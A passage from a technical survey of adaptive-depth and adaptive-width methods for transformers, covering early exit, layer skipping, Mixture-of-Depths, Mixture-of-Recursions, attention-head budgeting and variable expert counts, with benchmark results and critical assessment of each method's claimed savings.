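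Calibration can also refer to the confidence score instead of the threshold. A classifier is calibrated in this sense if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025) showed in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* that better-calibrated intermediate classifiers do not always make better exit decisions, contrary to what many researchers had assumed. If a photograph is too blurred for any layer to classify, calibrated classifiers correctly give low confidence at every exit, so the photograph goes through the whole network and is still misclassified.

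Kubaty and colleagues instead propose that a network should exit at layer $m$ if its prediction there is correct, or if no later prediction would be correct either. They trained small networks to predict whether to exit from the probabilities of the five most likely classes at the current exit and of the same classes at earlier exits. With a quarter of the full computation on CIFAR-100, a set of small images, accuracy was 71.4% for the original classifiers, 71.9% after calibration and 73.3% with the small networks' scores. In another test, a deliberately overconfident network gave a better trade-off between accuracy and computation than a calibrated one.

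Their experiments all used image classification. In text generation, a token that even the full model would get wrong still becomes input for later tokens, so an early wrong guess could do more harm than the full model's wrong guess. But CALM's threshold procedure accepts any confidence score, so the two ideas could work together.

### Missing keys and values, and slow neighbours

A four-layer model might write two texts, A and B, in one batch. At the first step, A's token exits after layer 2 and B's needs all four layers. At the second step, the reverse happens. The four tokens need 2 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 12 layer computations instead of 16. But each step includes a token that needs layers 3 and 4, so the server runs all four layers both times and saves almost nothing. Looped models lose savings in batches for the same reason.

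Stopping early causes another problem for A's second token. At layer 3, that token has to attend to the earlier tokens of its text, but A's first token stopped after layer 2 and so has no key or value at layers 3 and 4. Running those layers for the first token would supply the missing keys and values, but it would undo the saving from stopping early.

CALM fills in the missing hidden states by copying, as Elbayad and colleagues did. If the first token exits at layer 2, CALM uses its hidden state from that layer at every higher layer, multiplying it by each layer's own key and value matrices. This takes far less computation than running the layers. To measure how much copying affects quality, Schuster and colleagues let each token exit at the first layer whose top token matched the last layer's, so that only the copying could change the output. The summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, against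 38.32 for the full model. Copying the keys and values instead of the hidden state lowered the score to 23.02, because each layer computes them with different matrices.

Bae and colleagues repeated the first test on larger models and longer outputs, and the copies did much worse. On summaries of news articles, the loss grew from 0.22 points in a small T5 model to 1.00 in a large one. On longer summaries, each covering several articles, the score of a T5 variant for long texts fell from 37.62 to 29.63. They also timed CALM on six datasets, using the large T5 model for four and the long-text variant for the other two, with the threshold set to keep 99% of the full model's quality. On four of the six, CALM ran at only 0.65 to 0.86 times the full model's speed, because checking confidence after every layer and making keys and values from the copies took time. The original speedups came from an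 eight-layer model and a different implementation, so CALM's gains evidently don't carry over automatically to other models and implementations.

### FREE: delaying the deep layers

Bae and colleagues' alternative, FREE, allows only two depths. A token either stops after a fixed number of early layers, for example six, or runs through the whole model. When a token exits early, FREE postpones its deeper layers until a later token needs the full model. It then runs those layers for all these tokens together, which takes little longer than running them for one. The later token then attends to real keys and values. With a threshold of 0.9 on dialogue summaries, FREE scored 48.89, against 46.35 for copying in the same model.

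FREE keeps the early layers' tokens even where the deeper layers would have chosen differently. Correcting them raised quality only slightly in most tests and reduced speed. Comparing their choices still shows how often the early layers are right at each level of confidence. FREE uses this to adjust the threshold while serving the first few prompts of a new dataset, and 3% of the prompts gave nearly the same threshold as all of them. This partly addresses the problem of changing inputs, since FREE can detect disagreements that CALM can't, but it has no statistical guarantee.

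With the threshold chosen this way, FREE ran between 1.18 and 2.16 times as fast as the full model on the six datasets. Quality stayed within about 1.5% on five of them and fell by about 3% on translation.

### SkipDecode: one depth for each position

*SkipDecode* (Del Corro, Del Giorno and colleagues, 2023) solved both problems by setting the number of layers by position instead of choosing it for each token. Every text in the batch uses the same number of layers at the same position, so no text waits for another. The number falls steadily as the output grows, on the reasoning that a longer context makes later words easier to predict. An earlier token has therefore always run at least as many layers as a later one.

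SkipDecode also skips layers instead of exiting early. Each token runs the first layer, skips the lower and middle ones, and runs its remaining layers at the top of the stack. Earlier tokens ran at least the same top layers, so the keys and values that a later token needs have already been computed. In a 32-layer model with a target speedup of two, the number of layers per token falls from 22 to 11 over the sequence. With a target of five, it falls from 8 to 5.

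Del Corro and colleagues report speedups of two to five times with negligible loss of quality on three text-generation tasks. These speedups are targets based on the average number of layers used (16 of 32 for a twofold speedup), not on time measured on a loaded server. The amount of computation is predictable, but the depth no longer depends on the content of the text. If a long answer ends with its hardest calculation, the model performs it with the fewest layers.

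### LayerSkip: checking what the early layers write

Ordinary training does little to make a language model settle on its prediction in early layers. In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) found that, on one coding prompt, the 32-layer Llama 7B needed 23.45 layers on average to reach its final choice of token, so even a perfect exit rule would have saved only about 26% of the computation. They therefore retrained Llama models, skipping layers at random during training, later layers more often than early ones, and adding a prediction loss at intermediate layers, which all shared one output matrix.

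Retraining improved the early layers, but not enough to replace the full model. When it stopped halfway through its layers, Llama 2 7B answered 4.1% of open factual questions correctly after retraining, compared with 0.06% before. The full model answered 23.2% correctly. Stopping early reduced accuracy much less on multiple-choice questions, because the model only has to choose one token from a few options and errors can't accumulate.

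LayerSkip therefore uses the early layers only to draft. They write several tokens one after another, and the remaining layers then process all the drafts in a single pass. The system keeps the drafts before the first one that differs from the full model's output, replaces that one with the full model's token, and starts drafting again. This is a form of speculative decoding, which usually needs a separate small model to write the drafts. Because both stages belong to one model, the drafts' keys and values in the early layers remain valid, and the checking pass adds those in the deeper layers, so none are missing.

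Suppose a 32-layer model drafts four tokens with its first 8 layers. Drafting takes 4 × 8 = 32 layer passes, and checking the four tokens together in the remaining layers takes 24, so four correct tokens take 56 passes instead of 128. If the second draft is wrong, the system gets two tokens for 56 passes instead of 64. If the first is wrong, it gets one token for 56 passes instead of 32.

When it chooses the most probable token at each step, LayerSkip produces the same text as the full model. Unfamiliar input can make more drafts fail and slow the system down, but it can't lower the quality, so LayerSkip needs no tolerance or calibration set. It saves time but not operations, because every output token still passes through every layer and rejected drafts add work. Elhoushi and colleagues measured speedups between 1.34 and 2.16 times. Checking can't recover the accuracy lost in retraining.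 On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the full-depth accuracy of Llama 3 8B fell from 66.5% to 60.5%.

### Early exit on a busy server

Research on serving systems in 2025 and 2026 has returned to the batching problem. Liu, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX*, measured what happens when a server makes a whole batch exit or continue together. They used a LayerSkip version of Llama 2 13B that could exit after layer 15 of 40, in batches of 64. The two tests were school mathematics problems and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks:

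| Rule for the batch | Tokens that exit (mathematics) | Accuracy, mathematics | Accuracy, BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early exit | none | 26.4% | 46.8% |
| Each text served alone | 50.7% | 21.6% | 43.0% |
| Exit only if all tokens agree | 0.5% | 25.2% | 46.2% |
| Exit if most tokens agree | 83.5% | 3.2% | 13.2% |
| Exit if any token is ready | 100% | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| DREX | 53% | 20.8% | 44.0% |

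When batches exited by majority vote, 17% of the tokens in the mathematics test exited before their own exit rule allowed it, and accuracy collapsed. Requiring the whole batch to agree preserved accuracy but left almost no early exits. CALM's guarantee may therefore not hold if an operator calibrates a threshold on single texts and then serves them in batches under a majority rule, because that is a different exit rule from the one that passed the test.

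Letting each token stop at its own layer doesn't save much time by itself either. On Nvidia's GB200 chip, Llama 2 70B takes 25.4 milliseconds per step for 16 texts and 28.1 for 47, because loading the parameters takes most of the time. Sorting the tokens at each layer, as Da and colleagues' software does, therefore gained at most 7.0% in Liu and colleagues' tests on this model.

DREX, implemented in the open-source serving software vLLM, holds back the tokens that need the deep layers and runs those layers for all of them together once every few steps. If 90% of tokens exit a quarter of the way up and the deep layers run at every seventh step, six short steps and one full step take as long as 2.5 full steps. A text produces 5.2 tokens on average in that time, because it pauses whenever one of its tokens is held back. The speedup is about 2.1, compared with 3.1 for a single text served alone.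 While a text is paused, its keys and values stay in memory and its user waits.

In a second mode, a waiting text continues from the early layers' guess, and the next deep pass confirms or rejects that guess, much as in LayerSkip. It doesn't check tokens that exited with enough confidence. With the exit rates above and 40% of the guesses correct, Llama 2 70B ran at 2.22 to 2.24 times its normal speed. Those exits were synthetic, at rates Liu and colleagues set to find out how much a server could gain. With real LayerSkip models, the system produced news summaries 1.58 to 1.91 times as fast, but they scored up to 1.4 points lower on ROUGE-2, a measure of shared word pairs. Current early-exit models lose a lot of quality when they reach a 90% exit rate, and better serving software can't change that.

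## Skipping layers under a fixed budget: Mixture-of-Depths

The amount of computation an early-exit system saves varies from text to text and is known only after the text has run. In *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024), the designer fixes the budget in advance by setting how many tokens may enter a layer, and a router chooses which ones. The other tokens skip the layer and reach the next one unchanged. SkipDecode also fixes its budget in advance, but it assigns depth by a token's position, whereas the Mixture-of-Depths router chooses based on the tokens themselves.

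### How a layer chooses its tokens

Each routed layer has its own router, a single vector of trained weights $w$ as long as the hidden state. Multiplying it by the hidden state $x_i$ of token $i$ gives one number, the token's score:

$$r_i=w^{T}x_i$$

The layer ranks the tokens of the text by score and takes the $k$ highest, which is called top-k selection. The number $k$ is the layer's capacity. The hidden state after the layer is

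$$x_i'=\begin{cases}x_i+r_i\,f_i(\tilde X) & \text{if token } i \text{ is among the top } k\\ x_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $f$ stands for attention followed by the feed-forward network, and $\tilde X$ is the set of selected tokens. Selected tokens attend only to one another, because the rest have no keys or values at this layer.

With a capacity of 12.5%, a layer processes the 250 highest-scoring tokens in a text of 2,000. If the 250th-highest score is 0.6, a token with a score of 0.7 runs through the layer and adds 0.7 times the result to its hidden state, while a token with a score of 0.5 keeps its hidden state unchanged. The feed-forward network does an eighth of its usual work. Attention compares 250 tokens with 250 instead of 2,000 with 2,000, which reduces the number of pairs from 4 million to 62,500, or one sixty-fourth.

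The best design that Raposo and colleagues found alternates routed layers with ordinary ones. In a 32-layer model of this kind, 16 layers process all 2,000 tokens and the other 16 process 250 each, so the average token passes through 18 layers instead of 32. Individual tokens pass through between 16 and 32 layers, depending on how many routers select them.

Top-k selection is a yes-or-no choice that passes no gradient to the score, so the score gets its training signal from the multiplication by $r_i$. The gradient raises the score if a larger update would have improved the prediction and lowers it if the update did harm. A skipped token's score doesn't appear in the output, so training never measures what the layer would have done for that token. The router learns about skipped tokens only indirectly, because it applies the same weights to every token.

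CALM copies hidden states to fill in missing keys and values, whereas a Mixture-of-Depths model trains from the start with some keys and values missing. The training loss also covers later predictions, so a token whose next word is easy to guess may still be worth processing if later words depend on it. When Raposo and colleagues drew the scores at random as a control, the model did far worse than both the learned version and an ordinary transformer.

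### What the budget fixes and what it leaves open

During training, the number of tokens that enter the layer is fixed in advance at 250, whether the text is a nursery rhyme or a proof. Engineers can therefore plan memory and time ahead, and chips work most efficiently on blocks of data whose size never changes.

Whether a token gets the computation depends on how its score compares with the others in the same text. A token with a score of 0.62 gets in when the cut-off is 0.6, but misses out in a text where 250 other tokens score higher and fill the budget. A hard text gets no more computation than an easy one, because the router only distributes a fixed amount within each text. Raposo and colleagues saw some tokens enter nearly every routed layer and others almost none. In a preliminary analysis, the frequently selected tokens tended to be those where the model was less certain of the next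 word.

Top-k selection works in training, where the whole text is available to rank, but it is difficult to use during generation. Whether token 500 is among the top 250 of a 2,000-token text depends on the scores of the 1,500 tokens after it, which the model hasn't generated yet.

Raposo and colleagues tested two ways of choosing which tokens enter a layer without seeing later tokens. The first adds a second loss that pushes the scores of selected tokens, scaled to between 0 and 1, above 0.5 and the scores of the others below it. At run time, a token enters the layer if its score is above 0.5. The extra loss worsened the main training objective by about 0.2–0.3%. The second trains a small separate network to predict the router's choice from the same hidden state. Its training signal doesn't flow back into the model, so it doesn't affect the main objective. Its predictions were more than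 97% accurate soon after training began. On 500 million tokens of new text, a model using the predictor performed almost as well as with true top-k selection.

With either method, however, the number of tokens that pass is no longer capped. About 12.5% will pass if new text resembles the training text. If every token of an unusual text passed, the 32-layer model above would run 32 layers per token instead of 18, or 78% more. *AVERT* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the Mixture-of-Depths capacity as a limit that applies during training.

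Their own method gives each user's request a budget at run time, such as 60% of the layers on average, and feeds that number to the routers along with the hidden state. Training penalizes the gap between the budget and the layers actually run. On Llama models the average gap was at most 1.15 percentage points, so the amount of computation was predictable even though no hard limit enforced the budget. But with Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 42.5% at the full budget to 2.0% at a budget of 40%.

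### Training loss and speed

Raposo and colleagues compared routed and standard transformers trained with the same number of operations, at sizes from 60 million to 3 billion parameters. The routed models did up to 1.5% better on the training objective and took about as long to train. Loss improved as the researchers cut the capacity from 95% of the tokens to 12.5% (256 of 2,048) and got worse below that. Loss was also worse when they routed at every layer instead of every other layer.

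The saved operations can instead make the model faster. With the smallest training budget, a routed model of 220 million parameters slightly outperformed the best ordinary model, which was the same size, and completed each training step 66% faster. Both used the same total computation, so the routed model trained for more steps and saw more text. Part of its quality therefore comes from the extra data, but its lower computation per step remains an advantage after training.

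That speed applies to training, where a layer always gets its full quota of tokens. A server generating text handles one new token per user at a time, so the batching problem returns. If each token has a 12.5% chance of entering a routed layer, independently of the others, a batch of eight texts can skip the layer in only 34% of steps (0.875⁸). The 32-layer model would then run about 26.5 layers per step instead of 18, and with 64 texts it would run nearly all 32.

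Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026), a separate team, repeated the comparison in *X-MoD*. They trained ordinary and Mixture-of-Depths models with equal total computation on texts of 32,768 tokens, and measured the loss using a threshold, as generation requires, instead of top-k selection. The table also includes their own extension, X-MoD. The models in each row use about the same number of parameters per token on average.

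| Parameters used per token | Ordinary transformer, loss | Mixture-of-Depths, loss | X-MoD, loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 556 million | 2.773 | 2.692 | 2.503 |
| 936 million | 2.635 | 2.570 | 2.402 |
| 1.65 billion | 2.531 | 2.502 | 2.322 |

Mixture-of-Depths performed better at every model size, but its advantage shrank from 2.9% to 2.5% to 1.1% as the models grew. Its average score on six language tests was 1.1 to 1.7 points higher.

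Dong and colleagues attribute the modest gains to the alternating design. An ordinary layer and a routed layer with a capacity of one in eight together store two layers' worth of parameters but use only 1.125 layers' worth on an average token. The ratio of stored to used parameters is 1.78, and it stays below 2 however small the capacity. A mixture of experts has no such limit, and the extra parameters improve its predictions.

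X-MoD therefore places long runs of routed layers between ordinary ones. In the version shown in the table, each run has 48 routed layers and each layer processes one token in 16, so a token passes through three of them on average. Without a correction, successive routers keep picking the same few tokens, so X-MoD lowers a token's score each time a router selects it, until the next ordinary layer resets the count. In a test at the middle size with a shorter run of 16 routed layers, the loss was 2.476 with this correction. Without it, the loss was 2.657, which is worse than the ordinary transformer's 2.635.

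X-MoD models need more memory than ordinary ones. At the middle size, the X-MoD model in the table has 298 layers and 8.24 billion parameters, compared with 936 million for the ordinary model, although it needs only half as many operations per token. A smaller capacity also leaves each routed layer with fewer tokens to attend to, and below a certain capacity this hurts the model more than the additional parameters help it. The best capacity depends strongly on the length of the text.

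Expert layers can use a similar budget. Raposo and colleagues tried adding an expert that does nothing, and *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes the same idea in a large model from the Chinese company Meituan. The model's router picks 12 experts for each token, but some of the experts it can choose from are empty and need no computation. On average, eight real experts run per token, and training keeps this average within 1% of its target. Individual tokens use between 4.2 and 7.0 billion parameters. With the same total computation, this version had a lower loss than one that always ran eight experts.

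### Mixture-of-Recursions

*Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applied the fixed budget to looped models. The model's first and last layers each run once, and a token can pass through the block of layers between them up to two, three or four times, depending on the version.

At each iteration a router scores the tokens still in the loop, and the highest-scoring ones continue. The number that continue falls in equal steps. With three iterations and 2,000 tokens, the block processes 2,000 tokens, then 1,333, then 667, for a total of 4,000 passes instead of 6,000. A token that leaves the loop can't come back, so this is a kind of early exit, but one where a fixed number of top-ranked tokens continue instead of those that miss a confidence threshold.

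Bae and colleagues also tried choosing each token's number of iterations once, at the start. This avoids looking at future tokens, but it was hard to keep the tokens evenly spread over the three depths. Average accuracy on six tests was 40.0%, compared with 42.6% for top-k selection. As in Mixture-of-Depths, they store keys and values at each iteration only for the tokens that run it, which takes two thirds of the usual memory for three iterations. Storing only the first iteration's keys and values and reusing them takes one third, with an accuracy of 41.9%.

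The main comparison used models trained from scratch on the same collection of web text:

| Model | Parameters | Training operations (10¹⁸) | Training tokens (billions) | Loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 315 million | 16.5 | 20 | 2.782 | 42.3% |
| Loop, always 2 iterations | 167 million | 16.5 | 20 | 2.808 | 42.6% |
| Mixture-of-Recursions, up to 2 | 167 million | 12.3 | 20 | 2.775 | 42.9% |
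| Mixture-of-Recursions, up to 2 | 167 million | 16.5 | 27 | 2.751 | 43.1% |
| Mixture-of-Recursions, up to 3 | 118 million | 16.5 | 30 | 2.793 | 42.6% |
| Mixture-of-Recursions, up to 4 | 98 million | 16.5 | 30 | 2.820 | 41.6% |

The second and third rows give the best evidence for varying the depth, because the two models have the same number of parameters and saw the same amount of text. The adaptive one needed 25% fewer operations and had a lower loss. It also trained in 19% less time than the ordinary transformer. The accuracy differences, mostly under one point, are too small to be strong evidence. In a wider comparison with three iterations, Mixture-of-Recursions did worse than an ordinary transformer at 135 million parameters, but matched or often beat ordinary ones from 360 million to 1.7 billion, the largest size tested.

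Looping also eases the batching problem. Tokens at different iterations of a loop need the same parameters, unlike tokens at different layers of an ordinary stack, so a server can process them together and replace finished tokens with new ones. Bae and colleagues measured up to 2.06 times the throughput of an ordinary transformer, with somewhat worse predictions. That figure is for the four-iteration model and the largest batch that fits in memory, with answers averaging 256 tokens and no prompt.

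An operator can't easily adjust the budget after training, because training pushes nearly all the scores close to 0 or 1. Moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3 would admit hardly any more tokens. With CALM, by contrast, the operator can still set the threshold to any value.

### Comparisons with shallower models

A model that skips layers should outperform an ordinary model with fewer layers. Lawson and Aitchison (2025) tested this in *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers*, and their model did not. Earlier work had found that removing or swapping the middle layers of a trained transformer does less damage than doing the same to the first or last layers, so their gates skip a block of layers centered on the middle. Each layer in the first half adds a number, zero or more, to a running total for the token, somewhat as ACT does. When the total reaches 1, the token jumps to the matching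 point in the second half. In a 12-layer model, a token whose total reaches 1 after four layers skips the middle four and runs the last four. Later tokens can't attend to it in the layers it skipped.

Lawson and Aitchison's gates have no fixed quota. Without an added loss, the gates stayed open and the model skipped almost nothing, so they added one that steers the average gate value at each layer towards a target. They trained 12-layer models on about 10 billion tokens and compared them with ordinary models of 2 to 12 layers. For the same estimated number of operations, the skipping models predicted no better than the shallower ones. This estimate favoured the skipping models because it assumed that every closed gate saved all the work it could, while the actual computation was about the same as without gates.

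Lawson and Aitchison suggest that the benefit may appear only in larger models. Size can't be the whole explanation, because their models were roughly as big as GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters, while Raposo and colleagues' experiments began at 60 million. The comparisons also differed. Raposo and colleagues used the computation saved by skipping layers to train the routed model for longer, whereas Lawson and Aitchison trained every model on the same text.

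Results on images are mixed too. In *Attention Is All You Need for Mixture-of-Depths Routing*, Gadhikar, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) added routers to pretrained image models and trained them further. On ImageNet, the routed models usually beat shallower ones that used a similar number of operations. After retraining on smaller collections of cars, flowers and pets, most did worse than the shallower ones. At 12.5% capacity, the smallest routed model identified 75.8% of the cars correctly, compared with 85.1% for the matching shallower model.

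Gadhikar and colleagues also checked the routers' choices by removing one token at a time and measuring how much the loss changed. In some layers, the routers' scores correlated negatively with this measure of importance, so the routers tended to skip tokens that mattered. Scores taken from the previous layer's attention weights, which need no trained router, matched importance much better.

The savings in the smallest study are doubtful. *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* (Mohammed, 2026) tests Token-Selective Attention on six-layer models of about 5 to 6 million parameters, which predict text one character at a time. After every layer except the last, a small network gives each character a number $p$ between 0 and 1, and the model multiplies the next layer's update by $1-p$. Mohammed counts a character with $p=0.3$ as saving 30% of that layer, although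 scaling down an update does not by itself avoid computing it. By this measure the method saved 22.8% of the work on Shakespeare's plays, with a loss 0.4% higher than the ordinary model's, and 13.9% on Wikipedia text, with no drop in quality.

In training, though, every layer runs in full for every character, so these percentages describe how much the gates shrink the updates. The gates start at $p\approx0.27$, so by the same formula an untrained model already "saves" about 22%, and the 22.8% by itself is little evidence of learning. Training can change the gates, since a penalty 50 times as strong raised the saving to 50.4% at almost the same loss.

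At run time, characters with $p$ above 0.5 skip the feed-forward network, but attention still runs for every character. On an Apple M1 Pro chip processing 64 texts at once, skipping made the model 2.3% faster at the Shakespeare setting and no faster at the Wikipedia one. With a single text, the model ran at about half its normal speed.

Mohammed also reports that Token-Selective Attention had a loss 0.7% lower than early exit's at the same saving, but that advantage depends on a single threshold. At 22.7% saved, early exit had a loss of 1.4586, against 1.4482 for Token-Selective Attention. At the next two thresholds in Mohammed's results, early exit saved 25.0% with a loss of 1.4475 and 27.3% with a loss of 1.4439, so it saved more than Token-Selective Attention and had a lower loss.

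## Choosing how many attention heads to run: BudgetFormer

Mixture-of-Depths and its relatives turn whole layers on or off. A system can also turn individual attention heads on or off within a layer while the feed-forward network runs as usual. This idea grew out of two teams' 2019 finding that trained transformers can still work after many of their heads are removed.

### Removing heads for good

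Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, switched off the heads of a trained English–French translation model one at a time. Of the 96 heads that relate the words of the source sentence to one another, only eight made a statistically significant difference, and removing four of those eight improved the translations. They then removed heads from the whole model in order of estimated importance. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads, and BERT 40%, without a noticeable drop in quality, but quality fell sharply when they removed more. Some layers also needed several heads. Leaving only one in the decoder's last layer of attention to the source sentence lowered the model's BLEU score of 36 by at least 13.5 points.

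Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, gave each head a gate that further training could close. They removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English–Russian translation model and lost only 0.15 BLEU. The heads that remained longest had recognizable roles, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject. Models trained from scratch with the same number of heads did worse than the pruned ones, so the extra heads seem to help during training.

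These gates do not depend on the sentence, so a head whose gate has closed is off for every input and an engineer can delete its parameters. The pruned model is smaller, but it still does the same amount of computation for every token, whatever the input. Choosing heads for each input makes sense only if different inputs need different heads, and the 2019 evidence for that is weak. When Michel and colleagues repeated their tests on a different kind of text, the heads that had mattered most tended to matter most again.

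### How BudgetFormer chooses

*Adaptive Head Budgeting for Efficient Multi-Head Attention* (Faye, Mbaye and colleagues, 2026) describes BudgetFormer, an encoder that chooses how many attention heads to run and which ones. It classifies whole texts and does not generate text.

Each layer starts by averaging the hidden states of all the tokens into one vector $h$. A small network $f$ turns this vector into the share of heads to run, $s$, between 0 and 1. Another, $g$, gives each of the $H$ heads a score $z_i$. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and each head's output gets a weight:

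$$s=\sigma(f(h)),\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}},\qquad w_i=s\,H\,p_i$$

At run time, the layer keeps the $k$ heads with the highest probabilities, where $k$ is $sH$ rounded down, but at least 1. With eight heads and $s=0.4$, $sH$ is 3.2, so three heads run. If their probabilities are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.15, multiplying each by 3.2 gives output weights of 1.6, 0.8 and 0.48.

All the heads run during training, which avoids the problem of training a yes-or-no choice. Random noise added to the scores lets the model try different heads. Over the course of training, the noise shrinks to zero and the temperature $\tau$ falls from 2 to about 0.1. A head that scores one point above another gets 1.6 times its weight at a temperature of 2 and about 22,000 times its weight at 0.1, so the model ends up relying on very few heads. An extra loss term is meant to encourage an even spread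 of weight early in training and a concentrated one later, but the formula as printed would do the opposite, probably because of a sign error.

Another loss term keeps $s$ between 0.1 and 0.9, but within that range the loss does not penalize running more heads, whereas ACT's ponder cost penalizes every step. During training, all heads run and $s$ only scales the attention output, so it is not trained to represent the number of heads an input needs.

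### Accuracy and savings

Faye and colleagues compared BudgetFormer with an ordinary encoder of the same design, with four layers and eight heads per layer, on five classification tasks:

| Task | Average share $s$ | Accuracy, all heads | Accuracy, BudgetFormer | Operations saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | 8.5% | 98.3% | 98.6% | 3.2% |
| News topics (AG News) | 21.2% | 91.0% | 90.2% | 2.7% |
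| Film reviews, good or bad (IMDB) | 60.1% | 83.5% | 83.6% | 9.9% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 36.4% | 78.4% | 81.1% | 2.1% |
| Star ratings of reviews (Yelp) | 19.8% | 58.1% | 61.9% | 20.1% |

Accuracy rose clearly on two tasks and changed by less than a point on the other three. Four of the five tasks had no separate validation set, so the test set was also used for validation. The results don't show how much accuracy varied between training runs.

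Faye and colleagues also trained versions with a fixed share of heads to test whether learning the share matters. The best fixed share came within 0.1 points of BudgetFormer on DBpedia and 0.7 on film reviews, but was 3.7 points worse on Yelp and 5.1 worse on SNLI. With the share fixed at 100%, accuracy on DBpedia fell to 16.7%, although the ordinary encoder, which also runs every head, reached 98.3%. Faye and colleagues attribute this to noise from the additional heads. Another possible explanation is how the heads are weighted. If nearly all the probability is on one head, a share of 100% multiplies that head's output by almost 8, while a share of 10% multiplies it by 0.8. The learned share may therefore help partly by scaling the attention output, independently of how many heads run.

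Choosing the right heads clearly mattered. When random selection replaced the learned scores, with the share unchanged, accuracy on DBpedia fell to 75.1%.

The savings are small because heads account for only part of a layer's work. Suppose that the hidden state has $D$ numbers and the feed-forward network widens it to $4D$. Attention then uses four matrices of $D^2$ parameters each: one each for queries, keys and values, and one that combines the heads' results. The feed-forward network uses $4D^2$ parameters to widen the vector and $4D^2$ to shrink it. Leaving out the comparison of queries with keys, the share of a layer's operations saved by running half the heads is

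$$\frac{\tfrac12\cdot 4D^2}{4D^2+8D^2}=\frac16$$

Switching off every head would save only a third of the computation, not counting the comparisons between tokens. Those comparisons make the savings larger for long texts. When a token attends to as many tokens as the hidden state has dimensions, running half the heads saves 21%.

A 2019 measurement fits this estimate. When Michel and colleagues deleted half of BERT's heads, the model processed 17.5% more texts per second in batches of 16 or 64, which is about 15% less time per text. It was only 1.9% faster when processing one text at a time.

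BudgetFormer saves less than this because it still computes queries, keys and values for every head, and only the comparisons and the averaging of values shrink. On DBpedia the average share of 8.5% is less than one of the eight heads, so a typical layer ran one head, but the saving was 3.2%. Savings were larger on film and restaurant reviews, which are longer, so comparisons take up more of the total. Faye and colleagues' claim that the computation needed for attention falls in proportion to $s$ holds only when texts are long enough for the comparisons to dominate.

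### Routing each token to its own heads

BudgetFormer makes one choice per layer for the whole text, whereas Mixture-of-Head attention, or MoH (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), chooses heads for each token. MoH treats heads as experts. A router picks the highest-scoring heads for each token, a few shared heads always run, and the layer adds up the weighted results. *Mixture of Attention Heads* (2022) had already routed tokens to heads, but it added heads to make the model larger, while MoH keeps the usual number and runs only some of them. MoH runs the same number of heads for every token, just as an ordinary expert layer runs the same number of experts.

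On language models of 186 and 881 million parameters, running 50% or 75% of the heads changed average accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.5 points. Jin and colleagues also converted Llama-3-8B, and reported an average of 64.0% on 14 tests with 75% of the heads, against 61.6% for the original. Most of that gain came from the 300 billion additional tokens they had trained the model on before converting it. That adapted version, with all its heads running, scored 64.7% on a slightly different set of tests, where MoH scored 64.8%. MoH did worse on school mathematics, at 56.9% against 58.6%.

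The time savings are uncertain too. With half the heads running on a 512-token text, attention took 0.86 milliseconds instead of 1.38. But to make the comparison fair, Jin and colleagues ran both versions with sparse matrix multiplication, which skips zeros. Chips are built for dense multiplication, so the test doesn't show that MoH is faster than ordinary attention as servers run it.

Evidence from large language models is thin. Jin and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, and Faye and colleagues leave language models to future work. Recent large models have gates on their heads, but these gates don't save computation. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model with 11 billion active parameters that multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, depending on the token. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Evolution of Attention in Large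 Language Models* that even a gate near zero is applied only after the head's output has been computed.

Other recent systems leave the heads on and vary how far back each one attends. In Elastic Attention (Tan and colleagues, 2026), a router uses the input to assign each head either full attention or a kind that needs less computation and covers only part of the text. Zhao (2026), in *Asymmetric Attention Heads*, gave heads windows of 512 to 4,096 tokens. Several versions predicted text better than full attention in single training runs, but so did some with fixed windows, and the number of operations Zhao measured on the chip did not fall.

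### More experts for harder inputs

Feed-forward networks take two thirds of the operations in the estimate above, so varying the number of experts could save more than varying the number of heads. *Harder Tasks Need More Experts* (Huang, An and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed number of experts with a threshold. The router gives each expert a probability, and the layer adds experts in descending order until their probabilities sum to at least 0.4. If the top expert has 0.45, it runs alone. If the top three have 0.25, 0.10 and 0.08, all three run. The router could learn to run more experts by spreading its probability more evenly (seven would run if all 16 were equally likely), so a loss term penalizes high entropy.

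The model was trained on 100 billion tokens and ran an average of 1.76 experts per token in the tests. It scored 42.3% on five of the tests, compared with 41.6% for a model that always ran two experts. Most of the gain came from BIG-Bench Hard, where accuracy rose from 23.3% to 25.6%.

The measurements only weakly support the title. Tokens in BIG-Bench Hard used 1.87 experts on average, and those in the other tasks used 1.72 to 1.76. The number varied much more between layers, from as many as four experts at the bottom to one at the top. Huang and colleagues attribute the better accuracy to this distribution across layers. A designer could fix the distribution in advance without looking at the input, but Huang and colleagues didn't test such a model. Word fragments such as "tr", which can begin many words, got the most experts, and common words such as "to" and "that" got the fewest.

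Later work found a similar pattern. In *ProbMoE* (2026), a model that learned how many experts to run performed about as well as one with a fixed number, while running fewer. It gave more experts to rare tokens than to common ones, but few to numerals and concrete words. *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) fixes the total for a whole text, as Mixture-of-Depths does, and allocates it by ranking across all the tokens. With an average of two experts per token, a 1,000-token text gets 2,000 expert slots, and a hard token can use more than two. This ranking is as difficult during generation as it is in Mixture-of-Depths.

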